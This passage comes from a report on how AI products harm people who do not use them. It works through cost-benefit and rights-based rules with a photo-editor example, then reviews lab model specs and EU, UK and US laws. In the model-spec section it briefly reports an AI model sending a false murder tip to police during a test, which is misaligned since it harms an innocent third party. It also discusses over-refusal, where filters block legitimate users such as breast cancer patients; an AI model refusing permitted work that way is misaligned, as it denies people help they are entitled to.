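Referral may also deter people from asking for help. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase as a result. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) later compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of potential violence raised homicides by 5%. This is a single study, and the states may have differed in other ways, but the effect is large enough to take seriously. Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbot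 users react the same way.

This risk is a good reason to reserve police referral for imminent danger and to publish the threshold. Someone who admits to violent thoughts and wants them to stop should get help without a visit from the police. A user who names a victim, has a weapon and asks for the victim's schedule has a much weaker claim to privacy, and the lab should act even though it will sometimes be wrong.

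Outsiders can't yet judge whether OpenAI gets this balance right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company didn't break down its 200 referrals by outcome or place, give a figure for an earlier quarter, or say how many chats it ended or accounts it banned. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027, with updates every six months. To be useful, the report would need to state how many users the detector flagged, how many the reviewers cleared, how many referrals the police found credible, and how many attackers the company learned about only after they attacked.

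## Weighing harm to non-users against benefit to users

The photo-editing team can estimate from its tests how many people the editor will hurt. To decide whether to launch, it also needs a rule for weighing a large loss for a few people against a small gain for many. Economists, philosophers and the United Nations have proposed such rules, which can lead to different decisions about the same release.

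Suppose the editor would give each of the lab's 10 million users 1 unit of benefit over a year, where a unit is worth about an hour of free time. Users would also make sexual or humiliating pictures of 2,000 non-users, each of whom would lose 1,000 units, or about half a working year. The team could add a safeguard that checks requests and finished pictures. It would prevent 90% of the harm but reduce users' benefit by 3%, because it would sometimes block harmless edits. These are round numbers for simple arithmetic and don't come from the earlier tests. A real team would have to explain where its numbers came from, because the best design depends on whom one asks and how one defines harm and benefit, as Ziems and colleagues point out.

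### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis adds up all gains and losses, whoever bears them, and picks the option with the highest total.

| Option | Users' gain | Non-users' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without the safeguard | 10 million | 2 million | +8 million |
| Release with the safeguard | 9.7 million | 0.2 million | +9.5 million |

Under this rule the lab should launch only with the safeguard, which reduces the benefit to users by 300,000 units and the harm to non-users by 1.8 million. Even a lab that counted non-users' losses at a fifth of their real size would have to add it, because the reduction in harm would still count as 360,000 units. A company therefore can't justify leaving out an effective filter that takes little away from users by pointing to the millions of people who enjoy the product.

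In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a way to judge a policy without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Under Kaldor's version of their test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which lowered the price of bread but made landowners poorer. The photo editor passes this test even without the safeguard, because if every user gave up 0.2 units, each victim could receive 1,000 and each user would keep 0.8.

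However, the test doesn't require anyone to compensate the victims, so they may get nothing. Its defenders reply that people who lose from one decision will gain from another, so everybody is better off in the long run. That may be true of a country's road-building, but a girl whose classmates make fake images of her could lose again with each new image tool.

The test also requires a price for each loss, and the result can depend on whether the team asks what people would pay to prevent the loss or what they would demand to accept it. A teenager can't pay much to prevent a fake sexual picture of herself, but she might refuse any sum to allow one. In a 2002 review of such comparisons, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that people demanded on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. If each victim would pay 1,000 units but demand 7,000, using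 the higher figure raises the total loss to 14 million, and the release without the safeguard fails the test. With the safeguard, the loss is 1.4 million and the release still passes.

A strict sum would also include the pleasure of the people who make the pictures. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended adding up welfare, argued for leaving out preferences that come from malice. Including that pleasure makes little difference here, because even 10 units of enjoyment for each of 2,000 abusers would add only 20,000 units.

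### Extra weight for the worse off

Simply adding up harms and benefits gives a loss to a frightened 14-year-old the same weight as an equal gain to a comfortable adult. In the lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out an alternative, the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A team can apply this view by multiplying the losses of badly off people by a weight before adding everything up.

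Without the safeguard, the release fails if the team gives harm a weight above 5, because the 2 million units of harm then outweigh the 10 million units of benefit. With the safeguard, the release fails only if the weight exceeds 48.5 (9.7 million units of benefit ÷ 0.2 million units of harm).

The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to appraising public spending, gives more weight to money for people on lower incomes, using an exponent of 1.3. A pound for someone on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for someone on the median. On this scale, a weight of 5 corresponds to 29% of the median income, and a weight of 48.5 to about 5%. Victims of fake pictures aren't necessarily poor, but the comparison suggests that a reasonable person could choose a weight of 5 and that 48.5 is extreme.

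On the priority view, the extra weight depends on how badly off someone is, not on whether they use the product. A senator with a press office would get little or no extra weight, while a user who can't hold a mouse and edits pictures by voice might get a lot. The team should therefore weight each group separately. If half the victims are teenagers with a weight of 10 and half are well-off adults with a weight of 1, the weighted harm without the safeguard is 11 million units, and the release without the safeguard fails by 1 million.

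The figure of 48.5 is also too favourable to the lab, because it comes from comparing the full editor only with no release. The lab could instead offer an editor that works only on pictures without other people in them. Since 40% of the users' pictures showed somebody else, this version might keep about 6 million units of benefit and cause almost none of this harm. It is better than the full editor with the safeguard once the weight exceeds 18.5. A team will miss alternatives like this if it compares its preferred option only with doing nothing.

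### Limits that no total can override

Adding up benefits and harms can justify almost any harm if there are enough users. If the editor had a billion users instead of 10 million, and the number of victims stayed the same, the release without the safeguard would pass at any weight below 500. Many philosophers think this reasoning is morally wrong. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over arguments about the general good. If people have a right not to appear in a stranger's fake sexual picture, users' pleasure can't outweigh it, however many users there are.

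T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a way to find such limits. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To decide what is reasonable, one compares individuals' objections without adding them together. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks, and the staff can free Jones only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

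In the editor case, a user's objection to the safeguard is a loss of 0.03 units, while a victim's objection to omitting it is a loss of 1,000, so the test clearly requires the safeguard. But even with the safeguard, 200 people will still lose 1,000 units each, and no user would lose more than 1 unit if the lab cancelled the launch. Read this way, the test also forbids the safeguarded release. It would forbid commercial aviation too, because planes sometimes crash into people who have never flown.

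Scanlon answers that people can't reasonably reject an activity just because it carries a risk, provided those who engage in it take proper care. Others, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), compare what each person could expect before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose 40 million people appear in the users' pictures, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of becoming a victim, or an expected loss of 0.05 units. The safeguard reduces that loss by 0.045 units, while each user loses 0.03 units because of it. It is therefore still required, and the remaining risk seems small enough to accept.

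Some people face a much higher risk than the average of one in 20,000. Suppose half of the 2,000 victims come from a group of 200,000 teenagers at schools where pupils already pass fakes around. Each of these teenagers faces a risk of one in 200 and an expected loss of 5 units, which is more than any user gains. The release therefore fails the test for them unless it includes the safeguard, which cuts their expected loss to 0.5 units.

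This version has its own weakness, because the result depends on how much the lab knows. A lab that never looked for high-risk groups would have only the reassuring average. The rule works only if the lab has to look for these groups, for example with a screening score.

### Ranking by severity

The political scientist John Ruggie wrote the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles ask every company to find out how its business affects human rights, prevent or reduce harm, and help remedy any it has caused. When a company can't deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible.

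The severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects, and how hard it would be to restore them to their earlier position. A harm can be severe without rating high on all three. The UN human rights office says in its 2012 guide to the principles that a company may have to put a severe harm first even when it is unlikely.

For the editor, following the Guiding Principles can reverse the order that ranking harms by total loss would give. Suppose that, despite the safeguard, 200 people are still victims of sexual pictures and lose 200,000 units in total, while careless edits of street scenes annoy 3 million passers-by, who lose 0.1 units each, or 300,000 in total. A team that ranks by total loss would spend its next month on the passers-by, but under the Guiding Principles it would work on the sexual pictures, because they are far more serious and harder to undo.

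Users' enjoyment does not affect this ranking. According to the commentary on the principles, a company's other good works don't offset a failure to respect human rights. This prevents benefits to users from outweighing harm to non-users, even when there are more users. The principles set out what a company should fix first and require it to keep going, but they don't state how much remaining risk is acceptable at launch, so a lab could rank its harms perfectly and still launch too early.

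### Where the rules disagree

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Better than no release, but not the best option | Passes |
| Extra weight for the worse off | Fails above a weight of 5 | Fails only above 48.5, but a narrower editor is better above 18.5 |
| Individual objections, judged by outcomes | Fails | Fails |
| Individual objections, judged by risk | Fails for the most exposed teenagers | Passes |
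| Severity under the Guiding Principles | Fails, because the lab ignored a severe harm it could prevent | No pass mark; the lab has to keep reducing the rest |

A lab can add the safeguard without deciding which rule in the table is right, since they all require it. The rules differ on the 200 people the safeguard doesn't protect. If harms and benefits are simply added up, the benefit to users outweighs the harm to these people, but on the strictest reading of Scanlon, that harm is a reason not to launch the full editor at all.

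The most defensible approach for a lab is to combine the rules. It should first require any safeguard that prevents severe harm and burdens each user only slightly, whatever the total benefit. It can then compare the remaining options with a weighted sum. If the same small group keeps bearing the remaining harm, the lab should choose the narrower editor, even if the sum is positive.

### Should harm without consent count for more?

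People who choose a technology normally accept its dangers along with its benefits. Li and colleagues argue that generative AI breaks this pattern, because most of the harm in the incidents they studied fell on people who had neither chosen the technology nor shared its benefits. This seems to justify giving a non-user's loss more weight than an equal loss to a user.

There is evidence that people think this way. In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater when they are voluntary, as in skiing, than when they are not. Later surveys by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues showed that other features of a risk also matter, such as how much people dread it. But a weight of 1,000 can't be right as a moral rule for releases, because it would turn the 200,000 units of remaining harm into 200 million and block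 nearly any product that ever hurt a bystander.

Non-users' lack of benefit explains very little of the difference between harming them and harming users. A user who gains 1 unit from the editor and loses 1,000 has a net loss of 999 instead of 1,000. Consent explains more, but users rarely give meaningful consent to severe harm. Someone who clicks "I agree" may have accepted the risk of a bad recipe, but hardly the risk that a chatbot will encourage a suicide. Users and non-users are therefore in a similar position for the worst harms.

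The team also has to avoid counting the same wrong twice. Much of the harm to a person shown in a fake sexual picture comes from somebody using their body without consent. If the 1,000 units already include this harm, an extra weight for lack of consent counts it again.

Non-users have a stronger claim to protection than users because they can't avoid the harm by giving up the product, so the lab may be the only party both able and willing to prevent it. This is a good reason for the lab to act first on harms to non-users, but it isn't a reason to think an hour of their suffering is worse than an hour of a user's.

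A weight can also correct for missing information. If only one victim in five complains, a team that estimates harm from complaints has to multiply by 5 to get the total right, before applying any moral weight.

Critics of extra weight for non-users can reasonably reply that non-users also gain when a technology spreads. A grandmother who has never opened the editor may receive a restored wedding photograph, and patients benefit when their doctor's notes are better. If 30 million non-users gained 0.1 units each, the total would rise by 3 million, and the release without the safeguard would fail only above a weight of 6.5 instead of 5. The safeguard would still be worth adding. The grandmother's gain also does nothing for the girl in the fake picture, so it hardly matters on Scanlon's test.

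Another reply is that every public technology puts strangers at risk. Cars kill pedestrians, yet few people think everyone should stop driving. George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) argues that people may expose each other to roughly equal risks, but that someone who exposes others to a much greater risk than they impose in return owes them compensation. Most pedestrians also drive or ride in cars, but the risk from fake sexual pictures is far less mutual, since most of the victims seem to be women and girls. The comparison with cars also supports safeguards, because drivers need brakes, licences and insurance.

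Refusals can hurt people too, and this reply deserves the most attention. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues tell Anthropic's model that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. They list direct harms, such as withholding useful information or leaving someone without access to important resources. The photo-editing team should find out who bears the 3% loss. If everyone loses 0.03 units, few will notice. But the same 300,000 units could fall on 6,000 breast cancer patients who lose 50 units each because a nudity filter stops them from seeing how surgery might change their appearance. Their objection is serious, and the lab should give them a way through the filter before it accepts the average loss.

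### Does the blame belong to the user?

A company can accept all of this and still argue that it didn't cause the harm, because the user chose the photograph and typed the request. xAI called Grok a neutral tool. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describe responsible use as "a shared priority" and warn that people who break the rules may lose access.

This argument has a serious tradition behind it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people usually trace a harm back to the last free and deliberate act, and no further. By this reasoning, a shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't responsible if the buyer stabs someone with it. Without this kind of limit, everyone would be responsible for whatever others did with their work, and selling knives, cameras or paint would be too risky.

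But the limit has exceptions. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left the client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief was fully to blame, but the court still held the decorator liable because the lock was there to keep thieves out. A user's blame likewise doesn't reduce the lab's. A man who has an AI system undress a classmate's photograph can be fully guilty of that act, while the lab is guilty of launching the system without a filter.

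How much responsibility the lab bears depends mainly on whether it could have foreseen the misuse and how easily it could have prevented it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for the second factor, under which a person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The safeguard imposes a burden of 300,000 units and prevents an expected 1.8 million units of harm, six times as much, so leaving it out is careless by Hand's test.

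Requests to undress people are easy to foresee and fairly easy to block. Other misuse is foreseeable but hard to prevent. A user might place a colleague in an ordinary picture of a bar, then post it with a caption claiming she was drunk at work. The editor has no access to the caption, and a rule against pictures of bars would be absurd, so most of the responsibility stays with the user. Unanticipated tricks fall in between, such as a series of innocent-looking edits that together remove someone's clothes. The lab can hardly be blamed the first time this happens, but it can be if it keeps happening.

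Askell and colleagues draw a similar line for Claude. They treat direct harm as generally worse than harm that another person freely commits with Claude's help, and compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. If a user lies to get help, part of the responsibility shifts to the user. A photo editor falls between these two cases, because the user gives the order but the lab's system makes the picture. This is closer to picking a lock at a customer's request than to teaching a class.

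They also suggest imagining that 1,000 users send the same message, because the model's answer works as a policy for all of them. Suppose each user uploads a photograph and asks to see the person in underwear. If 999 of the pictures show the user, who gains 1 unit, and one shows a stranger, who loses 1,000, then agreeing to every request does slightly more harm than good. This is true even though 999 of the users did nothing wrong and the other one is to blame. The lab can keep most of the benefit by requiring a live face check for such requests.

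### What the labs' own documents promise third parties

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, included the aim of preventing serious harm "to users or others". It listed "potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake the model might make, and raised the case of a user who wants help harming someone. Its structure resembles a set of limits more than a weighing of harms against benefits. It forbade certain uses outright, such as child abuse and mass surveillance. Outside the restricted categories, the model was to follow its instructions and give users as much freedom as possible.

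In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. At least as written, both provisions help non-users.

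*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the spec. The outright prohibitions are the same. The description of the highest level of rules, which no user can override, now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and less on physical harm. A rule about controlling and reporting side effects has moved from that level to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz cites an AI model's assessment that the move changes little in practice, since users could already do much the same, but regrets it anyway. Side effects often fall on non-users, so a user who benefits from an action seems the wrong person to waive the rule.

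Under a new rule at the highest level, by contrast, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A rule like this might have prevented the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police during a test.

Anthropic's constitution addresses non-users more clearly. Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests it should consider, such as third parties. When the two conflict, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't break the safety codes that protect others. The constitution also lists factors for weighing a potential harm, including its probability, severity, and reversibility, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether they consented.

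Several of these factors match the UN's test of severity, but Claude is supposed to weigh them against benefits, which the Guiding Principles leave out. The constitution therefore comes closest to a weighted sum with a few absolute prohibitions, though it gives no weights. Claude should avoid responsibility for content whose risks to people inside or outside the conversation *clearly* outweigh the benefits, so in doubtful cases it should lean towards helping the user. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Guiding Principles. This would give outsiders a firmer standard for judging whether Claude had treated a non-user badly.

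Both companies' documents describe how a model should behave, but models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude and promise to describe the gaps in system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models.

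System cards are the natural place to report a model's effects on non-users, but their usual format isn't suited to it. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives scores for avoiding forbidden content in categories such as hate, personal data and sexual content involving minors. Readers can't work out from these scores how many people were harmed, or whether the people at risk were users or the people depicted.

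The labs' safety frameworks are the documents that set conditions for a release, and they concentrate on catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most victims of such a disaster would be non-users, so the framework protects them, but only against harm on that scale. A photo-editing tool used to make fake sexual pictures of 2,000 people would fall far below the threshold.

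Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to this way of treating risk. They argue that risks which look like objective properties of a model result from human choices about what to name and measure, and that a purely technical framing pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The labs can fairly answer that a pandemic would be far worse than any number of fake pictures, and that a framework covering every harm might draw attention away from the worst. But that is a reason to have a second set of release conditions for smaller harms, with a separate decision-maker, rather than no conditions for them at all.

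### A decision record

The photo-editing team should put its reasoning on one page before the launch. This invented example uses the combined rule, with a weight of 5 for harm to non-users.

| Entry | Photo editor |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with the safeguard to 1% of accounts; any wider release needs a new decision |
| Rejected options | Release without the safeguard; an editor for pictures without other people, which remains the fallback |
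| Who gains | 10 million users at full release: 10 million units a year (range 6–14 million) |
| Who loses | 2,000 non-users without the safeguard (500–8,000), about half of them teenagers; 1,000 units each (300–3,000) |
| Effect of the safeguard | Costs 3% of the benefit (1–8%); prevents 90% of the harm (70–95%) |
| Rule | Require any safeguard that prevents severe harm at little cost to each user; then count harm to non-users five times |
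| Result at full release | Plain sum +9.5 million (−1.7 to +13.9 million); weighted sum +8.7 million |
| Release conditions | Fewer than one in 1,000 requests to sexualise a person succeed, for women and men separately; results are private by default |
| Withdrawal | Three sexualised pictures in a daily sample of 20,000, or one confirmed sexual image of a child |
| Decider | Ingrid Pohl, chief safety officer, who reports to the board and has no bonus tied to the launch |
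| Dissent | Daniel Weir, user safety team: the safeguard will prevent closer to 70% of the harm, because the tests included few humiliating pictures without nudity |
| Next review | After 30 days, or as soon as the model or the sharing settings change |

The ranges matter more than the totals. On the weighted sum, Weir's 70% would lower the result from +8.7 million to +6.7 million, and 8,000 victims instead of 2,000 would lower it to +5.7 million. Either result would still pass, but both changes together would lower it to −2.3 million. The first stage should therefore measure both quantities. With 1% of accounts there will be too few victims to count, so the lab should record how many harmful requests arrive and have people check how many get past the safeguard.

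The ranges are also why the first stage is small. If every estimate fell at the worst end of its range, the weighted sum would be about −30 million for a full release and about −300,000 for a release to 1% of accounts.

The team should fill in the rule and the withdrawal limits before it sees the test results, because it is easy to lower a weight from 5 to 2 once the launch depends on it. Pohl signs as an individual, so that everyone knows whom to ask if the editor goes wrong. Weir writes the dissent in his own words, and Pohl answers it in writing. If the 30-day review shows that Weir was right about humiliating pictures, the lab will already know which tests to add and who should design them.

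## What the law requires before and after release

Some laws require an assessment similar to the photo-editing team's decision record, and others punish a lab for particular harms, but none requires a record in that form. These laws differ in whose harm they cover, when an assessment is due, who reads it, and what happens if it is poor. A lab can comply with several of them without considering the person in an edited photograph.

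### Yearly assessments for the largest services

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess the "systemic risks" of their design and use every year, and also before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence, and damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and dignity.

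Article 34 isn't limited to users' rights, so it covers a non-user shown in a fake picture. However, it applies only to systemic risks, which leaves out most individual cases. One false accusation against a landlord probably isn't a systemic risk, though a chatbot that regularly makes false accusations against private people could be.

The service must also reduce the risks it finds and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The public sees the assessments long after companies finish them. The first group of companies finished theirs in August 2023, but most people could not read them until November 2024. New Jersey's residents, by contrast, can read a polluter's impact statement at least 60 days before the hearing.

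X has published three of these yearly reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system". Article 34 covers both, though X might argue that Grok was a separate product from another company.

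The Commission opened an inquiry into Grok on January 26, 2026, partly to determine whether X should have assessed Grok's functions before adding them. More than ten months later, it hasn't reached a decision. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related system" so that platforms can't leave out whatever they like.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, while the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027. Because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI might assess only the uses that resemble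 search. Its report could then cover false answers about a landlord but leave out edited photographs and long conversations about a spouse.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had inadequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of these advertisements use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures and suggest that those figures profited from an investment. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly reports. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

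The announcement describes the harm as money that users could lose. It mentions the people scammers impersonate only to explain how the scams work, though these people may never have used Facebook and may have their reputations damaged. Advertiser verification, one of the remedies the Commission suggests, would protect them as well. But a company could satisfy much of this finding by measuring only users' losses, without counting the people impersonated.

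### The Online Safety Act and its gap for chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content with each other to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content. They must update this assessment before making any significant change, as the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains. They must also keep a written record, which the regulator, Ofcom, can demand. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

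Protection for non-users depends on criminal law. A service has to manage the risk that people will use it to commit certain offences, including intimate image abuse, stalking and fraud. A woman shown in a fake nude is therefore covered even if she has no account. The duty generally doesn't cover a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief, because defamation is no longer a crime in England, so he has to sue.

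Ofcom began investigating X over Grok on January 12, 2026, in part to establish whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). In an October 14 update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and dropped, for now, the duties that specifically protect children. It had not yet issued a provisional notice, the first formal step towards a fine, and planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

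Ofcom has also started to investigate other companies' risk assessments. On October 6 it opened its *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which also covers Meta's assessment of risks to children. A month earlier, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

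Many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside the Act. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that coverage depends on whether a service lets users interact with each other, provides search, or produces pornography. The Act covered Grok's pictures on X because X is a social network. In January, Ofcom was still assessing whether xAI might have breached the Act by providing Grok. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, acknowledged the gap that month and asked officials how to close it.

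The photo editor's assistant can search the web, so the Act probably covers at least part of it. If the lab removed web search and sharing between users, the editor could fall outside the Act, but a pupil could still download a fake picture and post it to a school group chat.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, including providers based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

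The ban has no minimum number of users or victims, and it protects the person in the picture whether or not they use the system. It covers two kinds of system:

- A system that the provider intends for making such material.
- A general system, such as the photo editor, that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The lab must account for foreseeable misuse, including workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Under this rule, xAI could not avoid responsibility simply by showing that a user typed the request.

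The regulation doesn't state how many failures are acceptable. The photo-editing team aims for its editor to comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests to sexualise somebody, and tests showing this would be good evidence that its safeguards work. But if rival editors fail only once in 100,000 requests, the team could hardly call its own safeguards state of the art. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so a lab could ask now for a clearer standard.

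The ban is much narrower than the team's own rule. The European Parliament and Council exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts don't show. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, and a tool that made only those would mostly be legal under the ban. So would a picture of a woman without her headscarf or of a teenager in a humiliating scene. The exclusions also protect clothing try-ons, cartoons, and medical simulations made with the patient's consent, including simulations for breast cancer patients that a crude nudity filter would block.

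The regulation's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material doesn't apply where national law provides a defence. Such a defence can cover tests of whether a system complies, but the exception doesn't give general permission to run them.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the EU ban on AI nudification apps, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services.

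On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers started, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026, reported with Benjamin Shultz). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

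The test shows how hard the ban is to check from outside. It doesn't prove a breach, because the person in the picture didn't exist, and one day is too short to judge a ban. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legally protected way to test the sites with donated photographs. A lab that has already tested its image editor on consenting volunteers could offer regulators the same procedure.

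### Two AI Act duties that mostly miss chatbots

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment could help protect non-users, but it is required only for certain high-risk systems. Under Article 27, an organisation must describe, before first using such a system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, and then notify the authorities of the results. The duty applies to organisations that use these systems rather than to developers. It mainly covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

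A bank that scores loan applicants with AI would have to do this assessment, while a lab that releases a photo editor to the public would not. The duty also hasn't taken effect yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the start date for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

*The code of practice for general-purpose models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires their developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only those that could spread on a large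 scale, so a developer could follow the code and write very little about false statements concerning private people.

The code's rules on incidents are more useful to an individual. Developers must report a death linked to their model within 10 days, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15, even if there is only one victim. Reports go to the AI Office, which has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

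New labelling rules took effect on the same day. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes must now carry a label and chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. A label can warn an employee that a call from an executive is fake, provided the fraudster hasn't removed it. It does little for a teenager shown in a fake nude, because her classmates may share the image even though they know it isn't real.

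### Fifty victims or a billion dollars

American states have written their frontier AI laws mainly to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

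Developers generally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as one. A single death or bodily injury can also count, but only if it results from loss of control over the model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first set the act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended law follows California's definition and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

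Most of the people in this account fall below these thresholds:

| Case | Why SB 53 would not require an incident report |
|---|---|
| Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer | Nobody died or suffered bodily injury |
| The professor whose stalker used chatbots to impersonate her | The chatbots followed the stalker's instructions, so the developer hadn't lost control |
| Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself | Two people died, and the model neither acted by itself nor escaped control |
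| The people in Grok's sexualised pictures | Users requested the pictures, and no number of them adds up to the kind of incident the law describes |

The New York law would give the same result, since it uses the same definition. Supporters can fairly answer that these laws were never meant for such cases, which belong under defamation, product liability and consumer protection law. A state office that received a report for every false answer would also have trouble noticing a dangerous one. But a lab's framework can meet all the requirements of SB 53 and still contain nothing about fake pictures of schoolchildren. The lab should therefore not present compliance with these laws as evidence that it has considered non-users in general.

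### Minnesota's penalty per picture

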